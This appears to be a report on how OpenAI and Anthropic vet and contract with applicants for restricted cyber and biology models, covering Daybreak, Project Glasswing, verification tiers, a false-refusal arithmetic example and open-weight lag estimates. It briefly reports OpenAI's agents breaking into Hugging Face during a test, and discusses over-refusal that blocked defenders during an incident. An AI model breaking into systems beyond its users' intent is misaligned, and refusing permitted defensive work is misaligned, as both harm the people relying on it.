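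The fourth factor differs from the others because it concerns how much good the applicant would do. A person could pose no danger and still score badly because their work protects only their own small business. There is a decent argument for this when access is scarce, and *Asymmetry by Design* also suggested favouring defenders whom others depend on. But the factor is a poor fit for a scheme that applicants might mistake for a background check. An applicant rejected on this ground has done nothing suspicious, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would tell them that.

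OpenAI wrote in its May announcement that, to widen access, it needs more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. The identity and company checks provide evidence about who the user is. At the application stage, OpenAI relies largely on the applicant's own description of the targets and the permission, which it backs with a contract.

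### What an organisation signs

OpenAI's access controls include legal attestations, identity verification, account security, monitoring and limits on use, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Organisations make their attestations in a participant addendum, which comes with the application form and adds terms to their existing agreement with OpenAI. These terms are not in OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, which has no section on Daybreak. The addendum still uses the programme's older name, Trusted Access for Cyber, so OpenAI may have changed some of the wording since.

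The customer first warrants that its answers in the form are "true and correct in all respects". The person filling in the form attests only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry. The customer's warranty has no such qualification, so an honest mistake could put the customer in breach. OpenAI's addendum is inconsistent about later changes. It requires customers to report "material changes", but the next sentence makes it a material breach not to report a change in any of the information. A cautious customer would report every change, even a new contact person.

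Customers may use the access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". The addendum prohibits many activities, including credential theft, social engineering (tricking people into giving something away), moving through a network after breaking in, and helping sanctioned entities. It exempts benign work such as malware analysis, teaching and authorised security testing, but only if the work doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without permission or give practical help to an abuser.

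A company that sends its own staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them would need that exception, because the exercise is social engineering and may collect passwords. The exercise probably qualifies, since the company has authorised it. OpenAI could still decide that the phishing kit would be just as useful to a criminal, and the addendum doesn't include criteria for deciding this.

Only the customer's own personnel with a valid need may have access. The customer may not share its credentials or the capabilities with outsiders, or sell the capabilities to them, without OpenAI's written consent. It is responsible for everything anyone does with those credentials and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use.

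The financial terms are harsher. If someone uses the credentials in a way that violates the addendum and a third party has a claim against OpenAI as a result, the customer must cover the damages and legal fees. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply to the addendum. Suppose an employee mistypes a network address and attacks a stranger's server, and the stranger wins $2 million from OpenAI. Even if the ordinary agreement capped the customer's liability at $100,000, the customer would owe the full $2 million plus OpenAI's reasonable legal costs. The indemnity covers "any use" of the credentials, so on a plain reading it could include use by someone who stole them. Only government bodies that can't legally accept such a clause are exempt.

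OpenAI can also take any action it considers necessary, in its "sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or impose new conditions. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to give notice or reasons, or to show that the customer broke a rule.

A provider of hacking tools needs to be able to cut off a customer quickly, and a hearing beforehand would defeat the purpose. But OpenAI could explain its decision afterwards without restoring access. The need for speed also doesn't explain why the power should cover threats to OpenAI's business, which could be much less urgent than an attack in progress.

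The addendum binds organisations, but everyone who uses Daybreak, including individuals, must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy. OpenAI summarises the policy as a ban on compromising computer systems. The ban includes dual-use work that is malicious or exceeds the permission given.

### Refusals, reapplications and waiting times

If an applicant fails verification, the verification page may offer another attempt, which doesn't guarantee approval. If the account remains ineligible, OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. They can help with technical faults, such as a page that won't load or a key that OpenAI's system doesn't recognise. OpenAI describes no appeal to anyone else.

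Organisations are slightly better placed because they can have an account team at OpenAI. If a company's approved status looks wrong, OpenAI tells it to send that team a correction request. This procedure is for mistakes in setting up an approved account, and OpenAI doesn't offer it as a way to contest a refusal.

OpenAI may withdraw approved individuals' access if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. To regain access, they have to restore the settings, verify their identity again and go through another review, which may end in refusal even though they passed before.

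OpenAI has also withdrawn access because of its own error. It removed some individual Blue accounts from the programme after fixing a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and asked the owners to reapply. They too have no guarantee of readmission. OpenAI reviews their applications under its current requirements, so people who joined before the hardware-key rule would now have to meet it.

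OpenAI publishes neither approval rates nor typical waiting times. In April it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In November it said that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, as The Vanguard USA reported. Applicants can't estimate their chances from these figures without knowing how many people applied.

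OpenAI doesn't say how long approval takes, only that the verification step may be quick and that the rest depends on its wider review. It says that after approval, a change to a project's settings takes up to about 15 minutes.

### Three invented applicants

An independent researcher who lives on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can meet most of the formal requirements in an afternoon. She needs a paid plan on a personal account, Advanced Account Security and a certified key before she can verify her identity. Her work also seems to qualify, because Daybreak users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. A bounty programme's published rules can provide that permission, as long as she stays within them. She can apply only for Blue.

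She can't tell how much her ten years of reported flaws would count, if at all, because OpenAI names no qualification, employer or number of past discoveries that would secure approval. She may also find Blue too restrictive. Some researchers say its limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting that The Vanguard USA relayed. OpenAI's help pages set no minimum size for an organisation, so she could register a one-person company and apply for Red, but it is unclear whether the company would pass the suitability checks.

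A 40-person security firm wants Red so that its consultants can attack clients' networks with permission and report what they find. An administrator can submit the form, the company can pass Persona's check, and a firm of that size can manage single sign-on. Its problem is with the published rules, which would clearly allow the testing only if the systems were its own.

OpenAI's documents differ on whether users may test clients' systems. The overview page permits tests on someone else's system if the user has explicit authorisation. The addendum permits authorised security testing by the customer's own personnel, which seems to cover consultants. But the onboarding guide restricts Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". The most likely reading is that an in-house team may test a supplier's system with the supplier's consent, while a firm that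 sells such tests needs another arrangement. Such a firm would be unwise to rely on the more permissive reading, because it could face unlimited liability.

That other arrangement is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Approved partners can use the models in security products, managed services and work for customers, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Members include Accenture, IBM and specialist security firms such as NCC Group and SpecterOps. The 40-person firm can fill in OpenAI's form, *Become a Daybreak partner*, which asks about the customer's need and what the firm hopes to build or deliver. OpenAI will use the answers to assess the firm's fit for "a future phase" of the programme. The firm can't tell when that phase will start, how many partners OpenAI wants or whether 40 people are enough.

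Which application a water utility should use depends first on who owns it. If a town runs the utility, it is probably a government entity and should use the government application. A private utility would normally apply as a company, unless its request directly supports work for a government. Protecting the pumps and treatment plant looks like the kind of work OpenAI wants to support. Protecting the billing system is less certain to qualify under the government application, because its terms exclude general corporate security. OpenAI doesn't explain whether that exclusion covers a public utility's office computers.

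Many small utilities would want an outside contractor to do the work. The government terms allow contractors within the approved scope, but the general terms allow only the customer's "own personnel". The addendum doesn't define that phrase, so a private utility should get OpenAI's written consent before giving a contractor the credentials.

The utility can also ask for financial help. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to explain what they protect and how subsidised access would help. Applying does not guarantee credits or access to a model, and OpenAI does not commit to a timetable.

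The utility will find it hardest to predict how OpenAI will judge its lack of expertise. OpenAI may ask applicants about their cybersecurity capabilities, and a utility with one IT employee would have little to report. The published factors could equally support admitting the utility, because it needs the help and thousands of households depend on it, or rejecting it, because one inexperienced person with a powerful tool might damage the plant or let someone steal the credentials.

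## Selection by invitation: Anthropic's partners and access for biology

OpenAI takes applications for its restricted models and then decides who gets access. Anthropic, by contrast, had already chosen the first organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026, under an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. It has since moved most of its restricted access to applications, first for security teams and then for biologists.

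### The first partners

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Nine are technology companies, one is a bank and one is a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them there.

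In March, Anthropic accidentally published a draft blog post that described Mythos as far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities. Shares in several security companies fell by between 5 and 11 per cent as investors reacted to a report on the draft by Fortune (2026). Two of those companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, later became launch partners.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the current price of Mythos 5.2. The scan priced earlier, which reads 500 million tokens and writes 20 million, would have cost $15,000 ($12,500 for input and $2,500 for output). The full $100 million would have paid for about 6,700 such scans, or roughly 130 for each of the first 50 partners. Unlike the credits,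 the donations could pay for people's time, which soon turned out to be the scarcer resource.

### The June expansion and the 100-million estimate

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a broader group than the first, with members in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members are vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations depend on.

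Anthropic took two sentences to explain what the partners had in common. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and it estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This describes the organisations that Anthropic had chosen, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company used it as a rule for choosing them. The 100 million can't be a minimum, since it applies only to "most" partners. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it made the estimates or what counts as being affected by an attack, which could range from having an email address leaked to spending a week without running water. An organisation therefore couldn't work out from this whether it would qualify, even if it knew everything about its own systems.

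If Anthropic did choose this way, it favoured organisations whose code runs in many places. A town's water utility with 50,000 customers falls far short of the figure. Even a company that supplied electricity to all of Germany's about 84 million people would fall short if Anthropic counted only its customers. A firm that sells control software to thousands of utilities could qualify, and the approach makes good sense there, because when the firm fixes a flaw, every utility that installs the update benefits without having to learn to use Mythos. But the vendor can't fix a utility's own mistakes, such as a default password that nobody changed.

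Independent researchers and penetration-testing firms miss out for another reason. Anthropic's test concerns an attack on the partner's own code, and those who look for flaws in other people's software may have no important code of their own. Their record doesn't count, however good it is.

Small open-source maintainers are a less obvious case, because a project run by very few people can still have enormous reach. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library that encrypts communications, and volunteers often maintain similarly widely used projects. These maintainers could easily pass a test of impact. A volunteer is more likely to struggle to meet Anthropic's security requirements, or to have no time to deal with the problems the model finds.

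Every new partner had to meet those requirements before getting access, but Anthropic didn't list them in the June announcement. In August it again mentioned "strict security control requirements" without giving details. The best guide is probably the list it published in October for the most sensitive tier of a different programme. That list includes sign-in methods that resist phishing, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Glasswing's requirements may be similar, but that is a guess.

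There is a reasonable case for starting this way. In May, Anthropic believed that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. It could watch 50 or 200 organisations more closely than thousands, and choosing widely used software meant that each place benefited more people. The arrangement would be much harder to defend if it became permanent. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

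### What the partners found

By 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Most had found hundreds each, and several reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Mythos also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

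Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it gives enough detail about this work to show how many of the model's findings hold up:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at six independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws of any severity, among those checked | 1,587 (90.6 per cent) |
| Real and still high or critical, among those checked | 1,094 (62.4 per cent) |

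The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Anthropic doesn't say whether the partners' 10,000 flaws went through a similar check. If that total is based on the model's own ratings, and those ratings were equally accurate, about 6,200 of the flaws would still be rated high or critical after such a check.

Fixing the flaws took much longer. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, including some that nobody had checked first. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. These were early figures, since software makers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

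These results are impressive for the model, but they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic chose the right partners. Nobody compared the partners with similar organisations that had no access. Mythos also found thousands of flaws in the open-source projects, whose maintainers weren't necessarily partners, so it seems able to find flaws in almost any software. A regional hospital group with access would very likely have found plenty in its own software. Counting flaws also makes a partner with a huge amount of code look like a good choice, whether or not it fixes them.

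The patching figures do support one part of Anthropic's approach, that of favouring organisations that own the code they scan. Claude Security, the scanning product, went on sale to Claude Enterprise customers around the start of May. In three weeks, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributes their speed largely to the fact that they were fixing their own software. Anthropic doesn't say how severe those flaws were, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. But these customers had only bought a business subscription and were using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so owning the code seems to have mattered more than being on a list of partners.

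The partners' later results are harder to interpret. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security in November said that each new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. Mozilla had been scanning with Claude all year, so this suggests that early access can't permanently rid a program of flaws. A partner that loses access to new models could fall behind again.

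### From invitation to application

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it promised to widen access soon through "a broader trusted access program". The government-ordered suspension came days later. By September, the planned programme had become two, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

Anthropic had already started its Cyber Verification Program by May. It gave security professionals looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

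| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Controls an organisation must attest to | A second sign-in step; API keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
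| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; reviewed with the US government |

Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about the evidence it wants. An established security firm applying for Red Team Access needs only one item from a short list, such as recent credit for discovering a published flaw or an accreditation from CREST, an industry body. A smaller firm without any of these can apply if it has been registered for a year, has public information about its testing services and employs at least two certified testers. It must also supply a recent client reference, a test report or a statement of work. In-house teams must show that their organisation has a real security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. They must also show that someone with authority over the systems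 approves each test beforehand.

The hypothetical applicants from the previous section would find this easier to follow. The bug bounty researcher could apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of her work, and might hear back in two days. Approval would give her access to Mythos, whereas OpenAI doesn't let individuals apply for the tier that contains its Cyber models. She would need Red Team Access to develop exploits with Mythos. The 40-person firm would know what evidence to collect, but it would need a second approval to work for clients, who may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. The water utility would probably apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure.

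Anthropic still has a good deal of discretion. Having the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval, and the company can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But a rejected applicant can reapply with better evidence after seven days, and an organisation that applies for a higher tier gets any lower one it qualifies for while it waits.

For organisations outside these programmes, Anthropic is extending the approach it uses in Claude Security, where customers get the model's results but can't prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes its work with security companies to build Mythos into their products. A hospital using such a product might receive a list of suggested patches but couldn't ask Mythos to write an exploit. In the same announcement, Anthropic created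 a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers with patching and other work. The fund is a sensible response to the backlog, although credits don't pay volunteer maintainers for their time.

Some access is still by invitation. Anthropic said in August that it was still working with the US government to add protectors of critical infrastructure to Glasswing. By mid-November, however, Anthropic was directing anyone who wanted Mythos to the two verification programmes, and its product page mentioned Glasswing only in an old announcement.

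Google both receives restricted access to AI models and grants it. It was a Glasswing launch partner, and its cloud service sold Mythos Preview to the other participants. It also uses the Fairwind Program, which Shao described, to restrict access to the version of its own Gemini 4 Argon with fewer safeguards.

### How biologists get access

Biology moved from invitation to application a little later than cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, Anthropic planned in June to give selected researchers Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards but without its biology and chemistry safeguards. It instead set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which uses Mythos. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. IntuitionLabs (2026) described the programme that month as invite-only. By 9 November, Anthropic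 was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply.

People with ordinary questions about biology don't need special access. Anthropic says its newer safeguards intervene 85 per cent less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than the safeguards Fable 5 launched with. Research requests still go to an Opus model. This can be a problem for a scientist who needs to repeat an analysis exactly, and IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to record which model answered and when a switch happened.

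Approved laboratories get a strong research tool. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. However, the advantage over Anthropic's other models may be small. On a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 per cent. On that kind of task, a biologist might gain more from looser safeguards than from the stronger model.

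The biology and cyber programmes are separate, so an organisation approved for one doesn't get looser safeguards in the other. Neither the September announcement nor the Mythos product page sets out what a laboratory must prove to qualify.

Anthropic also has its own interest in this field. It runs a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and hopes to find treatments for rare diseases, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), though a spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic may end up deciding whether to give its best biology model to scientists working on the same diseases.

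OpenAI has three routes for biologists:

- Trusted Access for Biology Research is for vetted organisations that want to use OpenAI's main models for legitimate biological work. They apply through a form.
- GPT-Rosalind, for advanced life-science research, covers OpenAI's most capable biology models and has its own access process.
- The Life Science Research Special Access Program is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. They ask their account representative for an application.

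The third is the closest to selection by invitation, because a laboratory without an account representative has nobody to ask for access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with making weapons.

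For the first route, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission. A veterinary school that wants help with a livestock vaccine should meet this requirement easily, while an advertising agency asking for the same help would have to explain how the work fits its mission.

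The contract then deals with how the institution supervises its own people. OpenAI's terms cover:

- policies on misconduct and a way for staff to report it, such as an anonymous channel
- controls against misuse by insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme

The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, unauthorised access or any breach of the terms. The terms also contain the same kind of indemnity as the cyber contract.

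### Checking a laboratory and checking a security researcher

When a security researcher wants to test a system, a provider can ask who owns it and whether the owner has agreed. That permission is the main difference between her work and a crime. Biology has no equivalent, because a disease has no owner who could agree to making it more dangerous. OpenAI instead requires the researcher's institution to authorise the work, and how much reassurance this gives depends on how careful the institution is.

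The researcher may also have a public record that a provider can check, such as published flaws credited to her. A laboratory's published papers might show that its staff are competent, but not whether it locks its freezers or notices when a technician orders something unusual. The controls in OpenAI's biology terms are promises by the customer, and a provider would need internal records or a visit to confirm them.

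This helps to explain why OpenAI's biology form is for organisations, whereas both companies let individuals apply for some cyber access. It also explains the attention to insiders. OpenAI's hardware-key rule for individual security users mainly protects against a stranger taking over an account, but in a laboratory the threat may be an employee who is authorised to log in. The difference isn't absolute, since Anthropic also requires background checks for its two higher cyber tiers.

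The provider can also see less of what happens in biology than in security. A security model may carry out an attack itself, which gives the provider's monitors a chance to detect it as it happens, but a biology model can give advice that someone follows days later in a laboratory the provider can't observe. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that real laboratory work will remain the final test in biology for some time. Harmful projects also need laboratory work, so the institution's own staff have the best chance of noticing one.

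Large universities and drug companies probably have most of these arrangements already. A three-person biotech start-up would find them much harder to provide. It can't divide sensitive duties among many staff, and the person it names to watch for insider threats would probably be a founder, and so one of the few insiders to be watched.

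## What vetting can and cannot establish

A provider that vets an applicant may want to know who the applicant is, whether anyone else could get into the account, whether the applicant has permission for the planned work, and whether the applicant intends harm. Intent matters most, but the provider can't establish it from a document or security key.

### Identity, account security, authorisation and intent

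| Question | Evidence a provider can get | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the applicant? | ID documents, company records | A criminal can apply under their real name |
| Is the account secure? | Hardware keys, single sign-on | The rightful owner can misuse it |
| Is the work authorised? | The applicant's own statement, a contract, a client reference | The statement may be false, or the permission may not cover the target |
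| What does the applicant intend? | Past work, and behaviour after approval | People with good records can still do harm, and intentions change |

OpenAI treats identity and account security separately. According to its help page, a person whose identity is still verified can lose access if their security setup no longer meets the rules. A hardware key is good evidence that the person logging in is the one OpenAI approved, but that person may still misuse the model.

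Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish what they do. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier restricted model, it added higher tiers for users willing to "authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders", which goes further than its automated identity check. A job in security makes malice less likely but doesn't rule it out, and some people who find serious flaws are hobbyists who couldn't provide evidence of such a job.

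Authorisation is harder to check, because the provider would have to know who owns the target. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set", which should keep the model out of systems outside that scope, but the user sets the scope. If a user claims a stranger's server as their own, a model that stays within scope will still attack it.

Anyone may download open-source code and look for flaws in it on their own computer without asking permission, and the harm begins only when somebody uses a flaw against another person's machine. A provider that asks for proof of authorisation therefore learns little about an applicant who wants to study the Linux kernel, even though a flaw there could expose a huge number of servers.

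The other three checks provide indirect evidence of intent, mainly because they make lying riskier. An applicant who has given a real name can expect the provider to trace misuse to them, and one who has signed a false statement may have to pay for the damage. These risks probably deter an opportunist far better than a state intelligence service, which can give an employee genuine papers and a plausible employer. Approving an organisation also covers many people, whose intentions may differ and may change after the checks.

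What users do after approval is better evidence, and OpenAI's continued monitoring gives it a chance to act on what it sees.

Vetting also covers only people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", as The Next Web reported. Misalignment here means the model does something its user didn't want. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, so no check on customers could have prevented that attack.

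### A worked example

Because a provider can judge intent only indirectly, it will approve some applicants who intend misuse and reject some who don't. The numbers below are invented to show how these mistakes add up.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the rest.

- Of the 100 malicious applicants, the provider refuses 90 and admits 10.
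- Of the 99,900 legitimate applicants, it refuses 4,995 (99,900 × 0.05) and admits 94,905.

The provider refuses 5,085 people, of whom only 90, or 1.8 per cent, are malicious. The rest have done nothing wrong. Even a check that sounds accurate can produce this result when legitimate applicants are so much more common than malicious ones. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against the person refused, and an employer or another provider would be wrong to treat it as a sign of guilt.

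The check still does some good. Malicious people make up 1 in 1,000 applicants but only about 1 in 9,500 of the people admitted.

The results change if one number changes and the others stay the same:

| Case | Malicious people admitted | Legitimate people refused | Malicious share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8 per cent |
| Wrongly refuses 1 per cent, not 5 | 10 | 999 | 8.3 per cent |
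| Catches 99 per cent, not 90 | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9 per cent |
| 1,000 malicious applicants, not 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 15.4 per cent |

Catching more attackers does not help the legitimate applicants a provider turns away. To help them, the provider has to get better at recognising them, for instance by accepting more kinds of evidence. In practice, reducing one error often increases the other, since a reviewer who refuses every doubtful case will catch more attackers but also turn away more honest people with thin records.

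By checking applicants, the provider in the original example keeps out 90 attackers but wrongly refuses 4,995 defenders, or about 56 for each attacker. The check is worth having if an attacker with access would do more than about 56 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. That seems likely for a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself, but is much less likely for a model that is no better than one the attacker could download for free.

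Both companies let some rejected applicants try again, which also changes the figures. If every rejected applicant tried once more with the same odds, the number of legitimate people shut out would fall from 4,995 to about 250, and the number of attackers admitted would rise from 10 to 19. The real benefit would be smaller, because an honest applicant whose documents fail once will often fail again for the same reason.

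A provider can't easily measure its own error rates. It may eventually discover that it admitted an attacker, but it will rarely find out whether someone it refused was dangerous.

### Errors in practice

The clearest known failure of a check is a fault in OpenAI's verification process, which led it to remove some individual Blue accounts. OpenAI had already disclosed the fault in an earlier version of its help page, written before the hardware-key deadline of 1 September, so the fault dates from the summer. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts the fault affected or exactly what went wrong. The system may have approved people without checking them properly, which would explain why OpenAI asked them to verify again. That would not mean that any of them were attackers, and legitimate users also lost access when OpenAI removed the accounts.

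Strict account security keeps impostors from talking their way in, but it can also delay or lock out legitimate owners. An owner who loses their keys and uses a recovery key has to wait 48 hours to complete the recovery. Someone who has lost every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account for good, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the rules.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was investigating the claim.

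Complaints about excessive restriction are much more common than reports of intruders, though this is partly because defenders who are refused access have good reason to complain, while successful intruders have no reason to reveal themselves. The Next Web calls refusal rates the sector's "standing complaint". The best-documented example is Max Justicz, the chief technology officer of a robotics start-up and a security hobbyist, whose case Fernholz reported in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* (TechCrunch, 5 November 2026).

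Justicz used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to look for flaws in code where he had found one several years before. He described the old bug and asked for others as bad or worse. Two hours later, the model had found a severe flaw that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code, and it issued a fix. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

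His experience is a good argument for letting hobbyists in. But OpenAI had to know very little about him. He said he joined by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, which an attacker with a licence could also have done. OpenAI has since made hardware keys compulsory for individuals, but that wouldn't have helped it learn why he wanted access.

Justicz also said that OpenAI seemed to have recently "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. This is one user's impression, not backed by a before-and-after test, but it fits with OpenAI's decision to withhold looser safeguards on Astra from people who have only Blue. His success shows that Blue was enough for finding bugs in source code, at least when he used it, even though it made almost no difference in OpenAI's test of advanced requests.

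Refusals may do the most damage during an attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during their incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. He thought Blue closed that gap. It can only do so for teams already approved, because a company under attack can't wait for a provider to review its application. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest cyber tier would be too slow for many incidents. Organisations that expect to need a restricted model in an emergency should therefore apply in advance, which adds applicants who have no immediate use for the access.

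### How long a restriction helps

In return for all these burdens, vetting delays attackers. A provider can keep them away from its own model, but sooner or later someone will release an open-weight model that does the same things. When OpenAI started its programme in February, it predicted that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure the delay. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that had performed about as well. It concluded that the two trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in tests of models released from January to September 2025.

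The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also used longer simulated attacks, including the 32-step attack on a company that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for cybersecurity even when it was released. V4-Pro's lag on the long attack was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

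Later evidence points to a similar delay, with large differences between tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry placed GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models in tests by the British and American governments, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was especially weak at writing exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder reported that the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent on that test and that Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels.

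Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that it had begun to solve scenarios on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on that test at the end of 2025, and closed models first solved some of its scenarios in early 2026. An attacker who wants to work through a weakly protected network may thus have a shorter wait than one who wants a new browser exploit.

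AISI calls the delay "preparation time". The argument for restricting access is that defenders can use this time to find and patch flaws first. OpenAI makes the same argument under the name "controlled acceleration", which means giving trusted defenders advanced capabilities quickly while keeping safeguards and monitoring in place.

The time is short, though. A four-month lead is about 120 days. If a fix takes the usual 90, about 30 remain for finding the flaw and getting users to install the patch. A seven-month lead leaves about 120 days for those two steps. Defenders who get access only halfway through the lead lose most of that margin.

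A few months can still make a big difference while models are improving this fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

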